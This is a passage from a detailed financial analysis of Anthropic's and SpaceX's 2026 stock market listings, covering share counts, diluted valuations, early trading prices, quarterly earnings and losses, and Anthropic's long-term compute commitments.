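The 7.58 billion is probably the number of Class A shares, the only class that trades on Nasdaq, though Google Finance does not label it that way. That count would leave out the 3.71 billion non-voting Class N shares that Amazon and Google own, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A valuation has to include Class N shares because they have the same claim on profits as Class A shares.

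Google Finance and StockAnalysis's *Anthropic, PBC (ANT) Stock Price, Chart & News* also valued the company at $1.09 trillion at the offer price. That valuation is consistent with the 13.09 billion shares that Anthropic expected to have when the roadshow began. Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* takes this count from the prospectus of 10 November. Anthropic then enlarged the offering, which raised the count by about 1%.

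### Why did the price rise 41% but the value 56%?

In May investors paid $589.01 a share for Anthropic, according to Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies. Anthropic appears to have since split each share into ten, which makes the May price equivalent to $58.90. An offer price of $83 is 41% higher, the same rise that Stanciuc reports. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's June Share Price Supports an Implied Value Near $998 Billion* (2026) also supports a ten-for-one split, because $998 billion divided by its count of 16.94 billion shares is $58.91.

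Over the same period Anthropic's fully diluted value rose 56%, from $965 billion to $1.51 trillion. The value rose faster than the share price, which rose 41%, because the number of shares also grew by 11%. There were about 16.4 billion shares in May ($965 billion divided by $58.90 a share) and 18.1 billion in November.

Anthropic issued about 1.27 billion of the additional shares in the public offering and the private placement. Roughly another half a billion probably came from staff awards and acquisitions. Most of these were already in EconoTimes' October count, which was 0.56 billion higher than the May figure.

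Anthropic's fully diluted value rose by about $540 billion. Of this, $395 billion came from the higher price of shares that already existed in May, $105 billion from shares sold in November for that amount in cash, and $40 billion from other new shares. The 41% rise in the share price is the better measure of how much more investors thought Anthropic was worth, because a company can always raise its total value by selling shares for cash.

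Even the 41% may slightly understate the change. Forge's entry for the May round shows a liquidation preference, which entitles investors to their money back before ordinary shareholders are paid if the company is sold or wound up. A share with that protection is worth at least as much as one without it, so the ordinary shares may have been worth less than $58.90 in May, which would make the $965 billion valuation a little too high.

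Comparing May's $965 billion with November's $1.10 trillion is a bigger mistake, because the first figure is fully diluted and the second covers only existing shares. The comparison gives a rise of 14%, which is too low.

### SpaceX is well above a trillion on every full count

SpaceX's value depends less on which share count is used, though its count of existing shares includes 1.3 billion that Elon Musk can vote but has not yet earned. According to SpaceX's filing of 3 June, Musk earns a billion of them only if the company reaches a series of market value targets and establishes a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. The other 302 million also depend on market value targets, and on SpaceX completing data centres beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year.

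The figures below come from that filing and include the shares from the banks' over-allotment option. Each of the last three rows adds to the row above it.

| Count | Shares | Value at $135 |
|---|---|---|
| Class A shares only | 7.46 billion | $1.01 trillion |
| Existing shares without Musk's unearned shares | 11.86 billion | $1.60 trillion |
| All existing shares | 13.16 billion | $1.78 trillion |
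| Plus staff options and stock units | 13.80 billion | $1.86 trillion |
| Plus shares promised to EchoStar for radio spectrum | 14.07 billion | $1.90 trillion |
| Plus shares for Cursor, if SpaceX buys it | 14.51 billion | $1.96 trillion |

Fortune's figure of $1.77 trillion for SpaceX counts all existing shares but not those in the over-allotment option. At that value, SpaceX was worth more than Musk's carmaker Tesla, which Fortune put at about $1.6 trillion.

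Only the first row gives about a trillion dollars, and it leaves out 5.7 billion Class B shares, each convertible into one Class A share. A data page that multiplied the price by the Class A shares alone would wrongly show SpaceX as worth about a trillion dollars.

The last row is the least useful for valuing the company as it stood in June, because SpaceX would receive a business in return for the new shares if it bought Cursor. The same is partly true of the EchoStar deal, which gives SpaceX radio spectrum. The staff row is slightly too high because it counts every option in full. The treasury method would remove about 49 million shares, which would change the rounded value by at most $0.01 trillion.

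The widely reported values, $1.5 trillion for Anthropic and $1.77 trillion for SpaceX, make the companies look closer in size than they were, because only Anthropic's figure is fully diluted. Counting only the shares that existed at closing, SpaceX was worth 60% more than Anthropic at the offer prices. Leaving out Musk's unearned shares reduces the gap to 44%, which is arguably a fairer comparison because Anthropic's count also excludes stock that its staff have not earned. On fully diluted shares, including those for EchoStar but not those for Cursor, SpaceX was worth 25% more.

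### First-day trading and prices since

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the offer price, and rose as high as $115.10. By 12:17 p.m. in New York they had fallen to $96. They closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price and 13% below the opening price.

SpaceX's shares, by contrast, kept rising after the open and ended their first day near $161. In each IPO, investors who had bought at the offer price had gained about $16 billion by the first close, counting the over-allotment shares. This is a rough estimate of how much more each company could have raised by selling at the first-day closing price, although some buyers might have ordered fewer shares.

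The table shows what Anthropic was worth at later share prices, based on 13.37 billion existing shares and 18.28 billion fully diluted shares. The fully diluted figure is Cape Fear Advisors' total plus the 147 million over-allotment shares, which that total appears to leave out.

| Date | Price | Value of existing shares | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | $1.11 trillion | $1.52 trillion |
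| 19 November, open | $111.50 | $1.49 trillion | $2.04 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.30 trillion | $1.78 trillion |
| 20 November, close | $88.91 | $1.19 trillion | $1.63 trillion |
| Week of 23 November, low | $73.85 | $0.99 trillion | $1.35 trillion |
| 25 November, close | $82.79 | $1.11 trillion | $1.51 trillion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $1.42 trillion | $1.95 trillion |
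| 2 December, close | $111.78 | $1.49 trillion | $2.04 trillion |
| 3 December, close | $119.68 | $1.60 trillion | $2.19 trillion |

The closing prices for 25 November and 2 December come from *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개* (Lee, 2026), a Korean analysis of the listing. For 20 November, MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives $88.30, while Zinner gives $88.91. The 61-cent difference amounts to about $8 billion across all existing shares.

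The closing price of $91.88 that one report gives for 4 December is probably from 27 November. It fits between the closes of 25 and 30 November, whereas on 4 December it would mean the shares had fallen 23% in a day.

Anthropic's existing shares are worth $1 trillion at a price of about $74.80. The price fell just below that level at its low in the week of 23 November, and "about a trillion dollars" was a fair description for much of that week. That description was out of date by 3 December, when the price was 44% above the offer price and about twice what private investors had paid in May.

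SpaceX's existing shares lost almost half a trillion dollars in value between their first close and early August. The values below use the June share counts and exclude the Cursor shares. The fully diluted figure includes the EchoStar shares.

| Date | Price | Value of existing shares | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June, offer price | $135 | $1.78 trillion | $1.90 trillion |
| 12 June, open | $150 | $1.97 trillion | $2.11 trillion |
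| 12 June, close | About $161 | $2.12 trillion | $2.26 trillion |
| 4 August, close | $125 | $1.64 trillion | $1.76 trillion |

SpaceX's existing shares would be worth $1 trillion at about $76 each. The August values don't establish the value in December, but the price would have had to fall another 39% after 4 August for "about a trillion dollars" to become accurate.

Anthropic's existing shares were worth $1.60 trillion on 3 December, close to the $1.64 trillion that SpaceX's were worth at the August close. On fully diluted share counts, Anthropic's December value was higher than SpaceX's August value. Because the prices are four months apart, we can't tell from them which company was worth more on either date.

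### What does the price measure when few shares trade?

Anthropic and its co-founders sold 1.127 billion shares to the public, about 8.4% of the existing total (Lee gives 8.6%, using the earlier count of 13.09 billion). SpaceX sold 4.9%. Most of the other shares were locked up, so trading in these small fractions set the value of each whole company.

Trading in a small fraction of a company's shares can change the market value of all of them. On Anthropic's first day, its share price fell by $15.50 between the opening trade and 12:17 p.m., which took about $207 billion off the value of its existing shares. By then, Google Finance had recorded trades in 312 million shares, equal to 2.3% of the existing total, and some of those shares had probably been traded more than once.

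The rise after 25 November was larger. The price went up 35% in a week, which added about $390 billion to the value of the existing shares. That was more than three times what Anthropic and its co-founders had raised in the whole transaction. Only about $33 billion of the gain was on shares the public had bought in the IPO.

A market price is the amount at which a buyer and a seller have just agreed to trade, usually for a small number of shares. Someone with a few hundred shares could sell them for close to that price. The price is a much less reliable guide to what Amazon could get for its 1.94 billion shares, which were worth $161 billion at the offer price. Amazon owns 1.7 times as many shares as the public bought in the IPO. To sell them all quickly, it would have to find buyers who had not wanted more shares at the current price, and it would probably have to accept less. Lichtenberg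 therefore calls the roughly $260 billion that Amazon and Google had gained on their stakes a paper gain.

A shortage of tradable shares can also push the price too high. The few available shares tend to go to the investors who value them most. Many owners who think the price is too high cannot sell yet, and other sceptics can bet against the shares only if they can borrow some. The price then reflects the views of optimists more than those of sceptics.

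The scarcity of shares is better evidence that a price will swing widely than that it is consistently too high or too low, so it does not establish that either company was overvalued. Buyers know that more shares will reach the market and can offer less in advance. Anthropic's price also fell below the offer price within a week of listing, when its shares were just as scarce as on the first day, so scarcity alone cannot keep a price up.

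Market capitalisation also does not show what it would cost to buy the whole company. A bidder would usually have to pay more than today's price to persuade reluctant owners to sell. It would also have to deal with Amazon's notes and the staff awards, which the existing share count leaves out.

The $965 billion valuation from May had much the same weakness. At $58.90 a share, the $65 billion that investors put in would have bought about 1.1 billion shares, or 7% of the fully diluted total. The valuation applied the price of those shares to all the others. Investors can test the listed price every trading day, which is an advantage over the May valuation.

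## How much do the two companies earn and lose?

In the third quarter of 2026, the latest quarter either company has reported, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and a net loss of $23.3 billion. SpaceX had revenue of $14.6 billion and a net profit of $4.4 billion. Both net results include large sums that did not come from running the business, and these exaggerate the difference between the companies. Without them, Anthropic lost $0.6 billion and SpaceX made $2.8 billion.

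### Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the exact third-quarter figures from Anthropic's amended prospectus. Revenue was $16,956 million, up from $1,382 million a year earlier. The first-quarter figures below are the first-half figures minus the second-quarter figures.

| Period | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Operating result |
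|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | – | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | $1.0 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | −$0.6 billion |
| Nine months | $33.2 billion | – | −$1.3 billion |

Growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentages. Anthropic added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. Lower prices explain a little of the slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52%, although the lower prices presumably also attracted some of the extra usage.

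Most of the growth seems to have come from existing customers. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which by the usual definition means customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much. More than 1,900 customers each spent over $1 million in the previous twelve months, and about 250 of them spent over $10 million. Because this revenue depends on usage, it can fall quickly if customers use Claude less or switch to a cheaper model.

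### How can one quarter be both profitable and loss-making?

In the third quarter, Anthropic had an adjusted profit, an operating loss and a much larger net loss. Each measure deducts more from the same revenue than the one before.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion |
| Most operating costs, including all compute | −$14.5 billion |
| **Adjusted operating income** | **$2.5 billion** |
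| Stock-based pay and any other charitable contributions | About −$1.1 billion |
| Donation-matching charge | −$2.0 billion |
| **Operating loss** | **−$0.6 billion** |
| Items outside operations, mainly the revaluation of convertible notes | −$22.7 billion |
| **Net loss** | **−$23.3 billion** |

Adjusted operating income leaves out stock-based pay and charitable contributions (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*). Anthropic pays for both largely with shares, which uses little cash but reduces the part of the company that existing shareholders own. An AI company cannot easily stop paying its staff in shares while its competitors do so. The adjusted figure is therefore a reasonable guide to whether revenue from customers covers the cost of serving them and developing new models, but it overstates what is left for shareholders.

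The operating result includes those costs and is the best single measure of how the business did in the quarter. It leaves out interest, tax and changes in the value of financial contracts. Net income includes everything, but in Anthropic's case one item is about 40 times the operating loss, so the total reflects almost nothing else.

### Expensive compute and a $2 billion donation charge

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing capacity bought at short notice and the $2.0 billion donation-matching charge.

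Deutscher reports that Anthropic normally books computing capacity 12 to 18 months in advance. For the third quarter of 2026, that meant ordering no later than the third quarter of 2025, when revenue was a twelfth of its later level. Demand exceeded Anthropic's expectations, so the company had to buy the missing capacity at short notice. The prospectus says this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts.

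The $5 billion that Deutscher calls a charge appears to be the whole cost of the short-term compute. Anthropic would have had to buy much of that capacity anyway, so only the premium over the normal price was avoidable. Even a small premium could have mattered, because Anthropic would have broken even if the same compute had cost about 11% less.

The donation charge did more than compute to turn Anthropic's profit into a loss, although news reports attributed the loss mostly to compute. Adjusted operating income, which is calculated after subtracting compute costs, rose by $0.3 billion between the two quarters. The costs it leaves out rose by about $1.9 billion, from roughly $1.2 billion to $3.1 billion. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

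Because of compute costs, adjusted profit rose little even though revenue rose by $5.4 billion. The adjusted margin (adjusted operating income as a share of revenue) fell from 19% to 15%. Had the margin stayed at 19%, Anthropic would have made about $0.7 billion more, enough to avoid an operating loss even with the donation charge.

The compute problem may be temporary, because Anthropic has signed long-term contracts for far more capacity. But it would return if demand exceeded the company's forecasts again. If demand fell short of them, Anthropic would have a worse problem, because it would be paying for capacity it could not use.

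### The $104 billion loss

Anthropic had a net loss of $104.0 billion in the first nine months of 2026, with $80.7 billion in the first half and $23.3 billion in the third quarter. Operating losses made up only $1.3 billion of the total. Almost all the rest came from revaluing convertible notes and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price).

Suppose a company borrows $100 with a note that the lender can exchange for ten shares. At $10 a share, those shares are worth $100, the same as the loan. The share price then rises to $25, which makes the shares worth $250. The note is now worth at least $250, so the company raises the liability in its accounts from $100 to $250 and books a loss of $150, even though it has not paid any cash.

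If the lender converts, the company issues ten shares and removes the $250 liability. It never pays the $150. If the share price falls to $15 before the lender converts, the liability drops to $150 and the company books a $100 gain, even though its business has presumably done worse.

The loss still reflects a real cost to the other shareholders, whose part of the company shrinks when the new shares are issued. The company received $100 for shares it could now sell for $250, and the lender gets the difference. Anthropic's fully diluted value already includes the shares that the notes can create, so an investor who uses that value and also deducts the $104 billion loss counts the same cost twice.

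Anthropic's cash balances confirm that it spent far less than $104 billion. It still held almost as much cash as it had raised. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion available, including a credit line it could draw on, according to Nolan.

Amazon's notes were probably the main cause of the third-quarter loss. They could convert into 1.84 billion shares, so a loss of $22.7 billion equals a rise of about $12 a share. Adding that to the June share price of about $59 gives $71, close to the bottom of the price range Anthropic announced in November. This check is rough because it assumes that the notes caused the whole loss and that their value moved in line with the shares.

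The listing did not end these losses. Anthropic will not have to revalue the notes that became shares at the IPO, but Amazon still holds notes that can convert into another 1.55 billion shares. If Anthropic keeps valuing them in the same way, each $1 rise in the share price will add about $1.55 billion to its losses. At that rate, the rise from the $83 offer price to $119.68 on 3 December would add about $57 billion. Unless the price falls sharply before the end of the year, Anthropic is likely to report a larger net loss for the fourth quarter than for the third.

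### SpaceX made its first profit since listing

SpaceX's accounts include xAI and X even for years before it owned them. On that basis, it made a small profit in 2024 and lost money in 2025 as AI spending grew. The table combines figures from SpaceX's June prospectus, its second-quarter results and *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026).

| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Net result | Capital spending |
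|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $14.0 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| 2025 | $18.7 billion | −$2.6 billion | −$4.9 billion | $20.7 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | −$1.9 billion | −$4.3 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $7.8 billion | −$0.1 billion | −$0.5 billion | $18.4 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $14.6 billion | $2.8 billion | $4.4 billion | $19.6 billion |

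SpaceX made its first profit as a public company in the third quarter of 2026 (Boucher, 2026, *SpaceX Q3 2026*). This was only the second quarter it had reported since listing. Over the first nine months of the year, it made an operating profit of about $0.7 billion and a net loss of about $0.4 billion.

SpaceX's net profit in the third quarter was $1.6 billion more than its operating profit, and the difference came from outside its three businesses. Interest on the money it raised in June probably accounts for some of it. The company had $100 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June, which would earn about $1 billion a quarter at 4%. But SpaceX also pays interest, which came to $629 million in the second quarter. The rest of the $1.6 billion must have come from other items, such as investments or tax. Operating profit is a better guide to whether the improvement can last.

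### Starlink pays, and AI spends

SpaceX's businesses used money differently in the first half of the year. The table uses adjusted EBITDA, which is operating profit before deducting depreciation, stock-based pay and a few smaller items. Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over the years a company uses it. Adjusted EBITDA minus capital spending is roughly the cash each business produced or consumed.

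| First half of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Adjusted EBITDA | Capital spending | Adjusted EBITDA minus capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | $1.6 billion | −$1.2 billion | −$0.6 billion | $2.2 billion | −$2.8 billion |
| Connectivity | $7.5 billion | $2.8 billion | $4.7 billion | $2.7 billion | $2.0 billion |
| AI | $3.4 billion | −$3.7 billion | $0.5 billion | $23.6 billion | −$23.0 billion |
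| Total | $12.5 billion | −$2.1 billion | $4.7 billion | $28.5 billion | −$23.8 billion |

The launch business loses money because of research, much of it on Starship. In the second quarter it had revenue of $962 million and would have made about $534 million without research and development, which cost $1,076 million. Customers paid for only 10 of its 38 launches that quarter, and most of the rest carried SpaceX's own Starlink satellites.

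Starlink has become more profitable while charging less. It had 12 million subscribers in June, twice as many as a year earlier, but they paid an average of $66 a month, down from $85. Sales to companies and governments grew faster than sales to households. The connectivity business's operating profit rose from 39% of revenue in the second quarter to 45% in the third, even though Gerut reports that Starlink added 1.6 million consumer subscribers, fewer than the 2.29 million analysts had expected.

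SpaceX's AI segment, now called "Super Intelligence", changed the most. Its revenue nearly tripled in one quarter, from $2.6 billion to $7.6 billion, passing connectivity's $5.3 billion and launch's $1.8 billion. Connectivity made $2.37 billion of the company's $2.79 billion operating profit, which leaves about $0.4 billion for launch and AI together. If launch lost money again, AI made an operating profit of more than $0.4 billion, after losing $1.3 billion in the second quarter.

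Much of SpaceX's new revenue came from renting out computing capacity, and Anthropic was probably the largest customer. Anthropic's contract from May sets a full rate of $1.25 billion a month. If Anthropic paid that rate throughout the third quarter, it supplied $3.75 billion, about half of SpaceX's AI revenue and a quarter of its total revenue. Because some of SpaceX's growth came from Anthropic's spending, the two companies' results are not independent evidence of demand for AI.

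AI profits could also shrink as depreciation from recent spending rises. SpaceX spent $15.8 billion on AI equipment and buildings in the second quarter alone. If those assets last five years on average, their depreciation will eventually add about $0.8 billion a quarter to its costs.

SpaceX's operations produced $6.8 billion in cash in 2025 despite the company's net loss, because depreciation and stock-based pay reduce profit without using cash. But capital spending exceeded that cash by $14.0 billion. In the first half of 2026, operations produced $3.5 billion and the gap grew to $25.0 billion. SpaceX made a profit in the third quarter, but the gap remained because capital spending was $5 billion more than revenue. Boucher reports that SpaceX plans to spend between $35 billion and $40 billion in the fourth quarter.

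### The adjusted profits are not comparable

Both companies publish an adjusted profit, but SpaceX's measure leaves out far more. Anthropic mostly rents its computing capacity, and the rent counts as a cost in its adjusted operating income. SpaceX owns much of its equipment and records the cost as depreciation, which its measure, adjusted EBITDA, excludes. A company that moved from renting chips to buying them would therefore report a higher adjusted EBITDA even if its computing cost the same.

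In the second quarter, SpaceX's adjusted EBITDA was $3.5 billion, or 45% of revenue. A measure much closer to Anthropic's, which adds only stock-based pay and restructuring costs back to the operating result, gives SpaceX $0.7 billion, or 9% of revenue. Anthropic's margin by its own method was 19%. In the third quarter, SpaceX made an operating profit of 19% of revenue before any adjustment, while Anthropic made a loss of 3%.

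### What would the companies have to earn to justify their value?

Neither company earns enough profit to make it a useful measure of the company's value, so investors often compare value with revenue instead. Annualised revenue is the latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four. It understates the coming year's revenue if a company is growing quickly, but it is more up to date than the previous year's total.

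The table uses fully diluted values. The October value for SpaceX assumes that the company has issued $60 billion of shares to buy Cursor. It also relies on an indirect estimate of the share price. Gerut valued Elon Musk's plan to give one share to each of about 72 million American children at $10.5 billion, which implies a price of about $146.

| Company and date | Fully diluted value | Annualised revenue | Value divided by revenue |
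|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, 11 June | $1.90 trillion | $18.8 billion | 101 |
| SpaceX, about 20 October | $2.11 trillion | $58.3 billion | 36 |
| Anthropic, 18 November | $1.52 trillion | $67.8 billion | 22 |
| Anthropic, 3 December | $2.19 trillion | $67.8 billion | 32 |

SpaceX's ratio fell by almost two-thirds in four months, even though its value rose, because its revenue had tripled. Anthropic listed at a much lower ratio, but by December its share price had risen enough to remove most of the difference. Anthropic's December ratio would be 24 if it counted only existing shares.

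A ratio of 32 means that investors are paying $32 for each dollar of current annual revenue. Suppose they want a return of 10% a year for five years and the company pays no dividends. Anthropic's value would then have to rise by 61%, to about $3.5 trillion. If its growth has slowed by then and investors will pay 25 times its annual profit, it would need a profit of $141 billion. If it keeps 25% of its revenue as profit after tax, it would need revenue of $564 billion, more than eight times its current rate. Revenue would have to grow by 53% a year to reach that level.

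| Profit after tax as a share of revenue | Anthropic's revenue in five years | Growth needed each year | SpaceX's revenue in five years | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $940 billion | 69% | $906 billion | 73% |
| 25% | $564 billion | 53% | $544 billion | 56% |
| 35% | $403 billion | 43% | $388 billion | 46% |

The 10% return and the multiple of 25 are only illustrative, and a higher multiple would lower the revenue needed. The calculation favors both companies by assuming that they issue no shares beyond those already in the fully diluted counts. SpaceX's growth is less secure if a single customer supplies a quarter of its revenue and can leave at short notice.

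PitchBook (2026), a private-markets research company, made a similar estimate for Anthropic before the prospectus became public. It calculated that to justify the $965 billion valuation from May, Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. That is five to seven times its current rate, or growth of roughly 50% to 60% a year. Anthropic would also need a gross margin of 40% to 50%, which is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, before research and most other costs. PitchBook put this margin at about 44% in the second quarter and estimated that a margin below 35% would cut the company's fair value by at least 70%. Anthropic's December value was 2.3 times the May valuation, so justifying it at the same margins would require considerably more revenue.

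Anthropic could reach these totals even if its growth slowed a great deal. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would pass an annual rate of $564 billion in about a year and a half. But the growth rate fell by two-thirds between the second and third quarters. If it kept falling by two-thirds every quarter, revenue would level off at about $84 billion a year. One quarter's slowdown is too little evidence to choose between these projections.

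Margins would also have to improve. Anthropic's adjusted margin in the third quarter was 15% before stock-based pay and tax, while the middle row of the table is based on a margin of 25% after both. Cheaper long-term compute would help Anthropic reach 25%, but further price cuts would make it harder.

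## What will the money pay for?

Both companies will probably spend most of the money on computing capacity for AI. SpaceX's IPO proceeds would last about seven months at the rate it planned to invest in late 2026. Anthropic's proceeds cover about 13% of the purchases and leases it has already signed for.

### SpaceX left itself free to change its plans

SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, the version of its prospectus filed on 3 June, lists AI computing as the first use of the proceeds, followed by rockets and launch sites, then satellites. Anything left over is for "general corporate purposes". SpaceX gave no amount for any of these and told investors that its management would have "significant flexibility".

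The list is therefore a statement of intentions. Investors may be able to sue a company that misdescribes its plans when it sells the shares, but they generally can't sue because it later changes its mind.

SpaceX's recent spending is a better guide. AI took 83% of its capital spending in the first half of 2026. If SpaceX keeps to its plans for the fourth quarter, it will invest $55 billion to $60 billion in the second half. That is about two-thirds of what it kept from the IPO, although its operations and its bonds also bring in cash. SpaceX set aside the bond money to repay its $20 billion bridge loan, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Inaugural Bond Issuance* (2026), so it did not need the IPO money for that.

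On the ground, SpaceX's next step was to expand Colossus II, one of its data centres near Memphis, with at least 220,000 more Nvidia chips and over 400 megawatts of computing power. That would add about 40% to the roughly one gigawatt its two main sites already provided.

SpaceX had spent more than $15 billion on Starship by June. It expected the current version to carry 100 tonnes and to start delivering payloads in the second half of 2026. Its satellite plans depend on this rocket. SpaceX estimated that one Starship could launch up to 60 of the next-generation Starlink satellites, which would add 20 times as much network capacity as a Falcon 9 launch. SpaceX has also agreed to pay EchoStar $19.6 billion in shares and cash for radio spectrum, mainly for satellite links to mobile phones.

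The IPO can pay for only the first steps towards data centres in orbit. SpaceX's long-term goal would require launching about a million tonnes a year. At $1,400 per kilogram, SpaceX's figure for its Falcon Heavy rocket in 2018, that would cost $1.4 trillion a year. SpaceX hopes Starship will eventually cut the cost to about $185 per kilogram, but the launches would still cost about $185 billion a year, more than twice what the company raised.

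### Anthropic has signed for $900.9 billion

Anthropic's contracts are a better guide to its future spending than a statement of intentions, because its suppliers can enforce them. On 2 November it reported $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, "substantially all" of them for compute and infrastructure (quoted in Rijo). Eight days later the total was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

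Lower totals still circulate. Anthropic left the overall figure blank in its October prospectus, so journalists added up the contracts themselves. Forlini (2026) arrived at $542 billion to $567 billion in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Kahn (2026) counted more of the contracts in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* and reached $750 billion.

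Anthropic has so far spent little compared with these totals. It spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, mostly for research, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). It spent another $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would need almost 23 years to spend $900.9 billion.

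The contracts require it to spend much faster than that in the next few years:

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |
| Total | $900.9 billion | |

Between late 2027 and 2030, the average annual bill is about three times what Anthropic was paying in the third quarter. The average is lower after 2030 mostly because few of today's contracts run that long, and Anthropic will presumably sign others.

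Published accounts of the filings allow a partial breakdown by supplier:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
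| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 | Yes, from spring 2027 |
| Leased equipment for its own sites | $125.2 billion | Five-year leases | Not reported |
| Other cloud companies, including Nscale and Lambda | About $85 billion | Not reported | Not reported |

The last row is the $475 billion of cloud contracts that Kahn counted in October, minus those with the four named companies. The rows add up to about $607 billion, which leaves at least $294 billion of Anthropic's total without a published supplier. The gap is larger if the total includes only the part of the SpaceX contract that Anthropic cannot cancel.

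The leased equipment is for a project called Anthropic Direct, which is meant to make the company less dependent on cloud providers that compete with it. Partners find the land and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment inside them.

The total excludes Anthropic's agreement to buy capacity on Google's AI chips, called TPUs, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on how much capacity arrives and at what price. This purchase brings its commitments to more than $1 trillion.

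Some of the total may never come due. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Anthropic, Amended* that $213.8 billion either depended on conditions such as a supplier raising finance or obtaining approvals, or was in contracts that can be terminated. Nearly all of that amount falls due after September 2027.

### How much must come from revenue or borrowing?

Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The share sale added about $117 billion after fees, for a total of roughly $249 billion. That covers 28% of the commitments and leaves about $652 billion to come from revenue, loans or further share sales.

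Anthropic has until 2045 to find that money, but the $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030 is more urgent. In the third quarter, it had about $12.4 billion left for compute after its other costs, not counting share-based pay and donations. If that amount stayed the same each quarter, it would add up to about $210 billion by the end of 2030. Adding the $249 billion would bring the total to $459 billion, just enough to cover the payments due by then.

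On this rough estimate, Anthropic could meet its present commitments until 2030 without any growth. It would then have almost no cash left, would still have to pay about $449 billion, and would have no money for Google's extra chips or any new contracts.

### Why buy so far ahead?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in, according to EconoTimes. Customers may go to competitors if Anthropic buys too little, but it may be unable to pay if it buys too much. Amodei said the company plans for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks could happen.

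The third quarter supports the first part of this argument, since Anthropic ran short of capacity and had to pay more for compute at short notice. Fixed contracts also helped its margins as it grew. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost about twice Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of revenue a year later. Anthropic attributes the improvement to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had already booked.

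The claim about the 10th percentile is harder to check because Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind it. Forecasts are also least reliable when a company has grown twelvefold in a year.

### What happens if demand falls short?

Anthropic's fixed costs would hurt it if its business shrank, though they help while it grows. The Google and Amazon contracts require Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. Sean calculates that the minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year, which is half of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter.

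At the end of June, Anthropic's customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue, while its own commitments are more than 80 times as large. About 80% of revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay for what they use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, though it expects its growth rate to decline.

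Anthropic has been trying to reduce the mismatch by offering businesses lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. The contracts make revenue safer, but the lower prices reduce the margin that would pay for the compute.

If a moderate fall in demand cut revenue by a quarter permanently, with other costs unchanged, the small surplus in the estimate above would become a gap of about $65 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic could narrow the gap by leaving the SpaceX contract, spending less on research or letting conditional deals lapse. To cover the rest, it would have to borrow or sell shares, probably at a worse price than in November, because investors would know why it needed the money.

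Late deliveries would ease the pressure, since Anthropic generally pays for computing capacity as suppliers deliver it. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from others was running late.

### Anthropic's contract with SpaceX has more than doubled

The widely reported figure of $1.25 billion a month is out of date. It comes from SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), and describes the agreements the companies signed in May. They have since enlarged the deal.

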